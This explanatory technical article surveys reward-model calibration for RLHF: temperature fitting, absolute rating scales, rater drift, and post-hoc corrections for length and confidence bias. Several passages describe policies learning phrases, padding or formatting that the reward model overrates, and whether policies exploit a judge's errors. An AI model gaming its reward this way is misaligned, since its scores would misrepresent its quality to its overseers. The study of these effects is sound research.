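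Isotonic regression assumes only that a larger lead never means a lower preference rate. It usually relies on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applied to models that score reasoning steps. The algorithm sorts the data by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the observed rate falls from one to the next. If four equally large groups of pairs have rates of 55%, 62%, 58% and 75%, it merges the middle two into one group with a rate of 60%. The resulting step function can follow an irregular curve, but fitting it takes more comparisons than fitting a single temperature. It also has no data for leads larger than any in the sample, which a policy tends to produce during training.

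All these methods use only the score difference, so they give the same probability to any two pairs with the same difference. Suppose half the pairs with a 1.2-point difference contain one much longer response, and people prefer the higher-scoring response in 50% of those pairs and 80% of the rest. A prediction of 65% for all of them is calibrated on average but wrong by 15 percentage points for each half.

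### What rescaling does to policy training

Dividing all rewards by a positive constant cannot correct a ranking error. If the reward model scores a bad answer 4 and a good one 3, dividing by the temperature of 1.94 gives 2.06 and 1.55, so the bad answer still scores higher.

In KL-regularized training, the division does change the policy, but only in the way a stronger penalty would:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{r_\theta}{T}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_\theta] - \beta T\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

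The factor $1/T$ in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so dividing rewards by 1.94 with $\beta=0.1$ gives the same optimum as keeping the rewards and raising $\beta$ to 0.194. A response that the reward model overrates by 0.5 would then become 13 times as likely as an equally good one, instead of 148 times. But a response that is actually better by 0.5 points would lose the same amount of reinforcement. If the training code rescales rewards to a fixed spread, the division has no effect.

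Bai and colleagues remarked that there was no good reason to use the preference score directly as the reward, and suggested that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might work better. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tests rewards transformed by an increasing function such as $\log\sigma(r)$. Under this function, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so the policy has little incentive to chase very high scores. In experiments that combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, policies trained without the transformation got worse at large KL distances, according to a separate evaluator model. The transformation reduced this decline. It doesn't change how any one reward orders responses, so ranking errors remain, although they may do less damage.

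An isotonic fit on pairs can't generally serve as a reward, because there may be no individual Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce all its probabilities. Suppose the fit gives 60% for a 1-point lead and 90% for a 2-point lead, and three responses are scored 0, 1 and 2. Bradley–Terry scores that give 60% for each neighboring pair must give 69% for the pair scored 0 and 2, not 90%.

### Measured calibration, from 2022 to 2026

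Bai and colleagues plotted how often their reward models agreed with crowdworkers at each score difference and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so their predictions were right more often than their scores implied.

The team trusted the scores only for text like the training data and within the range of scores it had tested. Accuracy fell when both responses scored highly. The project's final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from the original models, 70% on responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from RLHF policies. Accuracy can fall without a loss of calibration, because a calibrated model gives probabilities closer to 50% on hard pairs. But calibration did fail in the Elo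 comparison, where crowdworkers preferred later checkpoints by much less than the scores predicted.

Two years later, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that adding label noise to a reward model's training data lowered its calibration error on RewardBench. This can happen because randomly flipping 20% of labels makes even a unanimous preference look like an 80% preference, for which the best-fitting score difference is only 1.39. Noise therefore moves an overconfident model's predicted probabilities closer to 50% without adding any information about people's preferences.

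Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on *RewardBench 2*, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses and gives response $i$ this chance of being best:

$$P(i\text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

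(The paper prints the formula without the exponentials. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so the formula presumably uses scores that are already exponentiated.) Thies and colleagues then pooled the predictions for all four responses into ten bins and calculated the ECE. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that one small mistake can ruin an answer in the last two categories, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

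Accuracy and calibration are correlated partly because of arithmetic: if two reward models usually give their higher-scored response a 95% chance of being preferred, and both are right less often than that, the more accurate one will be better calibrated. The measurement also doesn't fit a temperature, so a reward model can do badly just because its scores are spread too widely, which dividing them all by a constant would fix.

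These figures don't directly measure pairwise calibration either. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items for which all six orders are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but gives the middle item of the two favored orders only a 17% chance of being best, when the true rate is 33%.

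In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses labeled by how users reacted to them in real chats, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The model's scores run from 1 to 4, so their differences are not in Bradley–Terry units. To convert score margins into probabilities, they fitted Platt scaling on half of the response pairs in the RM-Bench Normal benchmark. On the other half, they measured an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model.

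The reward model was more accurate on pairs with larger margins. About half the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of those. The logistic function, applied directly to a margin of 0.2, predicts 55%. Overall accuracy was 77.0% for the smaller version of the model and 78.4% for the larger, so accuracy on the other half must have been around 67–70%. A developer would gain most by paying for human judgments on that half, a use that Peng and colleagues propose but did not test. Their result also depends on the benchmark's labels of which response is correct, so it doesn't show that a 70% prediction corresponds to a 70% split among raters.

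### Why a calibration goes stale

A temperature fitted to a sample of response pairs reflects the average pair in that sample. When the policy changes, the mix of pairs changes, so the temperature may no longer fit, even though the reward model is the same.

As an illustration, take pairs with a score difference of 1.2. In 90% of them the lead reflects real quality, and people prefer the leading response 70% of the time. In the other 10% it comes from a phrase that the reward model overrates, and people prefer the leading response only 20% of the time. The overall rate is 65%, which gives the temperature of 1.94. Training then teaches the policy to use the phrase more often, until it accounts for 40% of such pairs. The overall rate is now

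$$0.6\times 70\% + 0.4\times 20\% = 50\%$$

At the old temperature, a score lead of 1.2 still gives a predicted 65% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. But that lead no longer carries any information about what people prefer, so the correct temperature is infinite, which gives a 50% chance.

More comparisons of the old outputs would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar argument about the reward model. If the reward model can't represent human judgments exactly, even unlimited data gives only the best approximation for the outputs it was trained on, which may not be the best approximation for a later policy's outputs.

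Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tracked how accurate a frozen calibration remained during training, which they say nobody had measured before on a policy's own changing outputs. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They fitted two Platt parameters on 1,024 solutions by four other language models, froze them, and used the resulting probability as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They checked the policy's solutions against an answer key that did not affect the reward.

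Over 100 training steps and 25,600 solutions, the ECE was 0.074 and the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, so the calibration did not worsen as the policy trained. In a second run, the policy trained only on problems that it had mostly failed at the start, and the reward added partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave these solutions a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were. The calibration sample had contained problems of mixed difficulty, so harder prompts were enough to make the judge overconfident. The share of wrong solutions that it accepted stayed at 9–10%, which suggests that the policy was not learning to exploit the judge's errors.

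The error also depended on the subject matter. On code, the ECE was 0.142 with parameters fitted to mathematics, and refitting them on 100 labeled code answers reduced it to 0.090. Another judge used the same underlying language model but read its probabilities directly from the next-word predictions. For that judge, the mathematics fit made calibration worse in all four other domains tested.

The stable result is encouraging but limited, because the developers tested their own judge, the run was short, and the correctness of a math answer is less open to dispute than a human preference. A policy that learns flattering phrases over thousands of steps could behave more like the illustration.

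A developer can check the predicted probabilities by having people compare fresh pairs from each new checkpoint. With 200 pairs near a score difference of 1.2, the observed preference rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 65% to 50%. Refitting the temperature would then make the predicted probabilities correct on average again, but the policy would still be training on the same ranking errors.

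## Can reward scores be placed on an absolute human rating scale?

Even if a reward model is well calibrated, its prediction that one answer has a 77% chance of beating another doesn't show whether either is good, since both could be excellent or both useless. To say that users would rate the average answer 3.8 out of 5, a developer needs a given score to correspond to the same point on the human scale for every prompt. Establishing that correspondence requires ratings, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't provide it, however many people make them.

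### Why comparisons leave the level open

Take a trained reward model and add to each score a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, such as +5 for every cooking question and −2 for every tax question. The difference between two responses to the same prompt doesn't change:

$$\big[r_\theta(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r_\theta(x,y_r)+c(x)\big]=r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss on within-prompt comparisons depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and people compare enough pairs to link all the responses to a prompt, the preference rates determine every score difference between those responses, but the constant for that prompt remains unknown.

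Comparisons between answers to different prompts would reduce these unknowns to a single constant for the whole scale. But raters would have to decide, for example, whether a recipe is better than a piece of tax advice, and the usual training data contain no such judgments.

The shift doesn't change the optimal KL-regularized policy either. With the shifted scores, the policy's formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y')/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}}$$

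and $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator. It also cancels on the way to the optimum, because policy gradient depends only on a response's score relative to the policy's average for that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, makes this explicit by sampling several responses per prompt and comparing each score with the group's average.

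In practice, one network scores all prompts, so its offsets are not arbitrary and can contain some information about quality, as in the filtering test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. But comparison training does nothing to make that information accurate.

### Where the level matters

A developer can train a policy without knowing the level of its scores, but several other uses depend on it:

- **Thresholds.** If a product withholds every answer with a converted score below 3, an offset of one point on tax questions affects every decision about tax.
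- **Filtering.** Selecting the highest-scoring answers from a mixed collection favors prompts with high offsets.
- **Monitoring.** With the offsets of +5 and −2 above, moving 10% of traffic from cooking to tax lowers the average score by 0.7, even if answers to both kinds of question are as good as before.
- **Comparing prompts.** A low average on tax questions could mean weak answers or a low offset.

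Combining several rewards takes more care. If a developer adds a helpfulness score and a safety score, the offsets still cancel, but the units matter, because doubling the spread of the safety scores doubles their influence. If the developer instead takes the lower of the two scores, so that a high helpfulness score can't make up for a low safety score, the offsets matter too.

Suppose answer P scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, answer Q scores 2 for both, and answers are ranked by the lower of their two scores. Q wins, 2 to 1. Adding 3 to every safety score would fit any comparison data equally well, because the differences between safety scores stay the same. But the lower scores would then be 3 for P and 2 for Q, so P would win.

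### How scores drift and spread during reward-model training

Training on comparisons depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it doesn't correct a drift in their overall level. An update that raises the chosen response's score by 3 and the rejected one's by 2 improves the loss exactly as much as one that raises the chosen score by 1 and leaves the rejected score unchanged. Average scores can therefore climb during training for reasons unrelated to quality, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons can end up with different average scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) warns that comparing the absolute scores of different reward models is not meaningful, because their ranges differ.

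Long training on the same pairs can also spread the scores further apart without adding information, because the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score grows. The loss is 0.13 at a lead of 2, 0.02 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly toward zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose.

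Label smoothing helped by limiting the spread of the scores. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\alpha$, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two responses' scores, $\log[(1-\alpha)/\alpha]$, which is 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$. It still doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

### Mapping scores onto rated anchor responses

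The cheapest way to get a level is to have people rate a sample of responses, called anchors, and fit a conversion from scores to ratings. The simplest conversion is a straight line:

$$m(x,y) = a\,r_\theta(x,y) + b, \qquad a>0$$

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can fit curved conversions from reward scores to human ratings. These conversions can't correct offsets that differ between prompts, because each one maps the same score to the same rating, whatever the prompt.

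Rating one response to each prompt solves this. If $y_0$ is the rated response and $h_0$ its rating, the conversion becomes

$$m(x,y) = h_0 + a\,\big[r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y_0)\big]$$

and the offset cancels. In an invented example, two answers to a cooking question score 7 and 5, and two answers to a tax question score 2 and 0. Raters give the better answer in each pair a 4. With $a=0.5$, the other two answers both convert to 3. A single line with the same slope would have put the cooking answers 2.5 points above the tax answers.

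This works best with a fixed set of monitoring prompts, since every new prompt needs its own rating. Any error in that rating carries over to the other responses to the same prompt. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 around the true average, using one rater gives each prompt's level a standard error of 0.8, and averaging four raters reduces it to 0.4.

Like a fitted temperature, a conversion based on anchors can become inaccurate as the policy changes. If a later checkpoint has learned to use a phrase that the reward model overrates by 2 points, the converted ratings of answers with that phrase will be 1 point too high, even if people rated the anchors carefully.

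### Reward models trained on ratings

A developer can also train the reward model to predict ratings directly, instead of converting its scores afterward. The usual loss is the squared error, $(r_\theta(x,y)-h)^2$, where $h$ is the human rating. Adding an offset to all the scores for a prompt now changes the loss, and the offset that minimizes it makes the average score for that prompt equal the average rating.

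HelpSteer2 is a dataset built to place reward scores on an absolute human rating scale. Its annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A reward model with 70 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80% of RewardBench's hard chat comparisons right, while the same base model trained on three other datasets got no more than 60%.

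Until 2024, no public dataset allowed a fair test of ratings against comparisons, because the two kinds of data covered different responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons of responses that also had ratings. After rating both responses to a prompt, annotators chose one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, meaning no clear preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

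The team then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
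| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The margin and scaled losses use the strength of each preference. Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction that comparison training had already moved them.

With 2,985 test pairs, sampling error on each score is at least about half a percentage point, so 92.7 and 93.0 are effectively equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. Their comparison tests only how models order answers, so a model that rated every answer one point too high would get the same RewardBench score as one with accurate ratings.

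Ratings and preferences contained different information. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Coarse rating scales miss small differences that comparisons pick up, which may explain why combining the two kinds of judgment worked best.

The combination also shows how easily comparison training can move a model's scores off the rating scale. The best model initially predicted ratings between 0 and 4. After comparison training and extrapolation, its scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.50 to 2.65. Extrapolation may have caused part of this change, but the comparison loss doesn't keep scores between 0 and 4 either. A developer who wants both accurate ordering and scores on the rating scale has to keep a rating term in the loss, fit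 a new conversion from scores to ratings afterward, or use a separate model for each.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend reward models trained on ratings for filtering data by an absolute threshold. They describe the models' scores as well calibrated because predictions usually stay within the range of the ratings. This is weak evidence of calibration, since a model that predicted 2 for every response would also stay within that range. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide direct support, finding that their reward models selected better answers when the loss included each prompt's mean rating.

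Training on ratings with squared error also distorts scores, because it pulls uncertain predictions toward the overall average. The best prediction for a response is the average rating of all the responses the model can't tell apart from it. An excellent answer that the model can't distinguish from a good one might get 3.4 when people would give it 4.5. Even if such predictions are right on average, few answers may score above a high threshold.

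### Losses that use the strength of a preference

A graded preference seems to offer some of the information in a rating without asking for one. Meta's Llama 2 team introduced a loss of this kind in 2023, which requires a larger lead when the preference is stronger:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

In the version tested on HelpSteer2, the margin $m$ is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 when it was rated slightly better and 1.31 when it was rated much better. The scaled loss by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplies the standard loss by $m$, which has the same effect as showing pairs with a strong preference more often.

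Neither loss sets the absolute level of the scores, because both depend only on score differences. They also change how those differences relate to preference probabilities. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response and everyone's preference is slight. The standard loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.39, which the logistic function correctly converts to 80%. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.15, which the same function would convert to 90%. A developer who wants probabilities from a margin-trained model therefore has to recalibrate it.

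Evidence on whether margins improve ordering is mixed. Margin loss did no better than the standard loss in the HelpSteer2 comparison. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported clear gains with margins calculated from the average score gap of ten reward models, without human labels of preference strength. Their models disagreed with the human label on about a quarter of the training pairs, so the accuracy of these margins depends on whether the models or the annotators were right.

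### Predicting a distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every whole-number grade from 1 to 9. The model reads these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits as its next word. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its grade is higher:

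$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p(s\mid x,y_1)\sum_{t<s}p(t\mid x,y_2)$$

If one response has a 60% chance of grade 8 and a 40% chance of grade 6, and the other is certain to get grade 7, the first gets the higher grade 60% of the time. The distribution can also represent disagreement. A response with equal chances of grade 2 and grade 8 has the same average as a response that is certain to get grade 5, but a developer might want to treat them very differently.

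Limiting grades to a scale from 1 to 9 doesn't by itself give them a meaning. In the example, the chance of winning stays at 60% when all the grades are lowered by 3. Training on comparisons also pushes chosen responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, so a good answer that lost to a better one may end up with a grade meant for bad answers.

The method therefore labels some responses bad (grades 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). When the chosen response is labeled good and the rejected one bad, training pushes their grades into those ranges. The final version, called region flooding tuning, loosens the boundaries so that training still pushes the two grades toward opposite ends of the scale.

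To test the absolute level of the scores, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained without quality labels generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Training with quality labels moved the good ones into the 7–9 range and the bad ones into the 1–3 range. Calibration error on RewardBench, measured with the three quality labels, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

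The expert sets contain only extreme cases, so a method that pushes scores apart should look good on them. Most threshold decisions concern middling answers, where pushing scores apart could do harm. A separation into three broad groups also doesn't show that people would see an 8 as one point better than a 7.

Quality labels had little effect on how the model ranked responses. With them, the 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the mixed results to coarse labels, which an AI system produced with light human correction. With carefully made labels for role-playing conversations, the top-scoring response was good 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% without labels.

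### Ratings in one person's units

Sometimes the relevant scale is one person's. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for five judges of research ideas: two PhD researchers and three language models. Each judge rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The researchers used a scale from −2 to 2, while the language models gave each idea seven scores, whose rescaled sum ran from 0 to 7.

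The training loss has two terms. The first compares the ideas for each request by rank, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it. The second, with a weight of 0.1 on the total score, penalizes the difference between predicted and actual ratings. Gu and colleagues then fit a straight line with a positive slope from each model's predictions to that judge's ratings, in the judge's own units. They did not try to put all five judges' ratings on a common scale.

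The constant in the line has no effect during policy training, because GRPO compares each idea only with others for the same request. The slope matters because the reward also subtracts penalties for unfaithful, infeasible or otherwise weak ideas. Each of the five quality penalties can reach 1 point for every judge, which is a quarter of the PhD researchers' 4-point range but only a seventh of the language models' 7-point range. The same weakness therefore lowers a human judge's reward by a larger share of the rating range.

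The final predicted scores have not been checked against actual ratings. For Claude Haiku, one of the language-model judges, the average predicted rating rose from 3.64 for ideas from the first training batch to 4.77 for ideas from the trained policy. But the reward model used in training made these predictions, and the final evaluation asked judges only to choose between pairs of ideas. Haiku preferred the trained policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1 in 57% of 76 pairs. The two PhD researchers did so in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, which could be due to chance. New ratings on the original scales would show whether ideas with a predicted rating of 4.77 are actually rated that highly.

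### Matching a rater's own distribution

People who agree on an answer's quality can still use a rating scale differently. One user may give a 5 to anything that works, while another reserves it for answers that could hardly be better. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to adapt a language-model judge's scores to individual users.

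The first shifts all the judge's scores by the same amount so that their average equals the user's past average, then rounds them and limits them to between 1 and 5. The second uses only the order of the scores and assigns ratings in the proportions the user gave in the past.

Suppose a user has given 5s a quarter of the time, 4s half the time and 3s a quarter of the time, and the judge scores four new answers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The user's average is 4 and the judge's is 3, so shifting the judge's scores up by 1, with a cap at 5, gives 2, 3, 5 and 5. Matching the proportions of the user's past ratings gives 3, 4, 4 and 5.

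The team tested the methods on Chinese conversations about planning tasks such as trips and recipes. They measured agreement with users' ratings using a version of kappa that penalizes large differences most. On a subset of 20 users, agreement rose from 0.281 to 0.339 with shifting and to 0.337 with matched proportions. A summary of each user's earlier ratings and preferences had raised it more, from 0.071 to 0.281. Even the complete method had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with ratings from all 90 users, so much of the remaining error must lie in the order of the scores, which rescaling barely changes.

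Matching the past distribution also assumes that the new answers are as good as the old ones. If a developer rescales each checkpoint's scores separately, a checkpoint that has become much worse will still get the user's usual average. To compare models, Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore map all scores through fixed reference distributions for each user, so one model's average can fall below another's. This assumes only that the user's scale hasn't changed, which they expect to hold best within similar tasks.

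### High rank agreement with the wrong level

In the managerial decision study, the judge ordered answers much as the experts did but scored them too low. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate interactive web pages for lessons, describes a reward that orders outputs well but scores them too high. This reward combines scores from language models shown images of each page with measurements from a program that tries out the controls, rather than using a trained reward model.

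To check the reward, the team had people rate 128 pages from 0 to 5 without seeing the reward scores. The Spearman correlation between rewards and ratings was 0.749. But with both scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the mean reward was 0.54 and the mean human rating was 0.25. On the 0-to-5 scale, that is about 2.7 against 1.25, so the reward was on average almost 1.5 points higher than the human ratings.

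The overall figure understates the error on most pages because it includes 18 pages whose controls didn't respond, which automatically receive a reward of zero. Human raters scored these pages only slightly higher, averaging 0.32 out of 5. For the other 110 pages, the mean reward is about 0.63 and the mean human rating is about 0.28.

Such an error doesn't prevent useful training, because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. The team could therefore mix slides and interactive pages in one run, even though the two were scored on different scales. But someone who read the average score as a measure of quality would think the pages were more than twice as good as human raters judged them to be.

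The team had already tried to improve the scale by giving the judge anchored score descriptions, which describe what a page deserving each score looks like. With the earlier instructions, scores crowded near the top. On 500 pages from one starting model, scientific correctness averaged 4.88 out of 5, and 91% of pages got the maximum. With the new instructions, the average fell to 3.54 and the share with the maximum fell to 3%.

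Agreement with the human ratings also improved. For the visual and content judges alone, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.672 to 0.741 and the Pearson correlation from 0.609 to 0.715. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't have changed either correlation, so the new instructions must have improved how well the judges distinguished between pages. But they didn't bring the scores down to the human level.

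The reported agreement may be somewhat inflated. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among versions of the instructions. The 128 pages came from just eight prompts and two models of very different ability, so some of the correlation may reflect how easy it was to tell the two models apart.

The level error is also uncertain because the ratings appear to come from one person. *CogEvol* attributes the error to the rater's heavier use of low scores, so a more generous rater could have halved the gap with the same pages and reward.

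### When raters use the scale differently

If one person's 3 is another person's 4, and both become stricter over time, there may be no human level for reward scores to match. One solution is to define the level as the average rating from a specified panel, following written instructions, at a specified time. This average can be measured, though its value depends on the panel and the instructions.

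Differences in strictness between raters do little harm if every rater sees a random mix of outputs from all checkpoints, because a strict rater then lowers every checkpoint's average by about the same amount. If strict raters mostly see outputs from the new checkpoint, it will look worse than it is. Adjusting each person's ratings to the same average can help, but only if everyone rated similar material. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality.

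To detect drift in raters' standards, developers can include the same anchor responses in every round of rating. Suppose the anchors averaged 3.6 in March and 3.3 in September, while the checkpoint tested in March averaged 3.9 and the one tested in September averaged 3.7. The raters have become stricter by 0.3, so the September checkpoint would have scored 4.0 by March standards, a slight improvement. The anchors should cover the whole range of quality, since raters may become stricter about excellent answers but not about bad ones. Raters also shouldn't see the same anchors so often that they remember their earlier ratings.

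Whether to apply such a correction depends on the purpose. The March standard is right for measuring technical progress. But if raters have become stricter because they are used to better chatbots, users probably have too, so the September standard is better for predicting current user satisfaction.

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of unequal scales, but raters still disagree about them. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 before the team removed outlying judgments and contested pairs.

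Judges also disagree to some extent about quality itself, and no rescaling can remove that disagreement. Gu and colleagues tested each of their reward models on the other judges' preferences, using a measure that depends only on order. For one of the PhD researchers, the model trained on that person's own ratings ordered 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings. The model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings ordered 46% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The average rating from judges like these therefore depends on how many of each kind are on the panel.

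## Correcting systematic over-scoring by length, confidence or source model

If a reward model gives extra points for length, stated confidence or the habits of a particular language model, a developer can estimate the average bonus from many responses and subtract it, without having people rate each one. This correction can fix ranking errors because it depends on a feature of the response, whereas converting scores to probabilities or ratings leaves the order of the responses to a prompt unchanged. However, it is hard to separate the bonus from points that the responses deserve.

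### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward score as the sum of two parts:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in characters, $b$ is the bonus for that length, and $r^*$ is the score the response would get without the bonus. Only the sum of $b$ and $r^*$ is observable. To separate the two, the method assumes that $r^*$ has the same average at every length across a large collection of responses. Any trend in the average observed score with length must then come from $b$.

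The correction works as follows:

1. Score a collection of responses and record their lengths.
2. For each response, take the others closest to it in length and fit a straight line through their scores, giving the closest the most weight.
3. Read off the line's value at the response's own length, $\hat r(|y|)$. Repeat the fit a few times with less weight on outliers.
4. Subtract $\hat r(|y|)$ from the response's score.

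Suppose an answer of 1,200 characters scores 1.6 and an answer of 400 characters to the same prompt scores 1.0. If responses of those lengths average 1.1 and 0.2 in the collection, the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. The method can therefore move under-scored short answers up the ranking as well as over-scored long ones down. It needs no human labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

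Huang and colleagues applied it to 33 reward models on RewardBench. The models' benchmark scores rose by 2.93 points on average, though the worst-affected model lost about 1 point. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised benchmark scores by 2.18 points, and combining the two methods raised them by 3.11. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

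RewardBench overstates the benefit of length corrections, because always picking the shorter response gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its hard chat category. The average gain was highest, at 3.14 points, when the team subtracted 1.4 times the estimated length bonus, which would make most of the reward models favor short answers. Some of the improvement therefore comes from how the benchmark's pairs differ in length.

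A comparison with human votes is more informative. The team used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank language models by their responses to 805 prompts, then compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena. The correction improved all eight reward models' agreement with a February ranking, raising one Spearman correlation from 0.87 to 0.97. With an August ranking that covered more language models, agreement improved for six and worsened for two, one of which fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Those two improved against a length-adjusted version of the August ranking, so the correction had evidently removed some credit that voters, rightly or wrongly, were giving to longer responses.

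The team also trained policies with DPO on pairs labeled with the corrected scores. In one of four setups, switching from the original scores to the corrected ones raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 41.8% to 51.4% and cut its average response from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The adjustment removes the advantage of longer responses, which the original scores had encouraged. The policy's average on eight other benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 61.9, still below the 62.7 it scored before DPO.

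### When longer answers deserve higher scores

The assumption that quality doesn't vary with length often fails. As an invented example, suppose people value an extra 1,000 characters of explanation at 0.3 points, while the reward model adds 0.9. The method subtracts the whole 0.9 as bias, so the corrected scores undervalue the longer answer by 0.3 points. It should subtract only 0.6.

Huang and colleagues multiply the estimated bonus by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it, so here $\gamma$ should be 2/3. A developer can't determine that value from the scores alone, but one with a few hundred human ratings could instead fit the curve to the errors (the converted score minus the rating). Any credit a response deserves for its length appears in both the score and the rating, so it cancels.

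*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a model that scores solutions to mathematics problems. In its training data, long responses were less often correct, so lower scores for longer responses were partly justified, and only the unjustified part needed correction. The amount of correction also affected the policy's behavior, because training made its responses longer or shorter, depending on which the remaining bias rewarded.

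Fitting one curve to all prompts causes a further problem. If tax questions get long answers and also have a high score offset, the fit will attribute the offset to length, and the correction will penalize long answers to every question. Comparing lengths only among responses to the same prompt avoids this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests length corrections this way, using best-of-N selection, and warns that correcting a single bias redirects optimization pressure. A policy that no longer gains from padding may still gain from headings and bold type. Correcting for several features at once is not necessarily better. When Huang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting together, the gain on RewardBench was 2.58 points, less than for length alone.

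Developers can also try to remove the bias while training the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that the lowest correlation between score and length among the methods it compares is still 0.468. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured correlations from 0.27 to 0.47 in recent reward models before correction. Longer responses may sometimes deserve higher scores, so a correlation of zero isn't necessarily the right target.

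### A preference for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favor high stated confidence even when the answer is poor. They took the response pairs in RewardBench, added an instruction to the prompt to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. Reward models then compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3.

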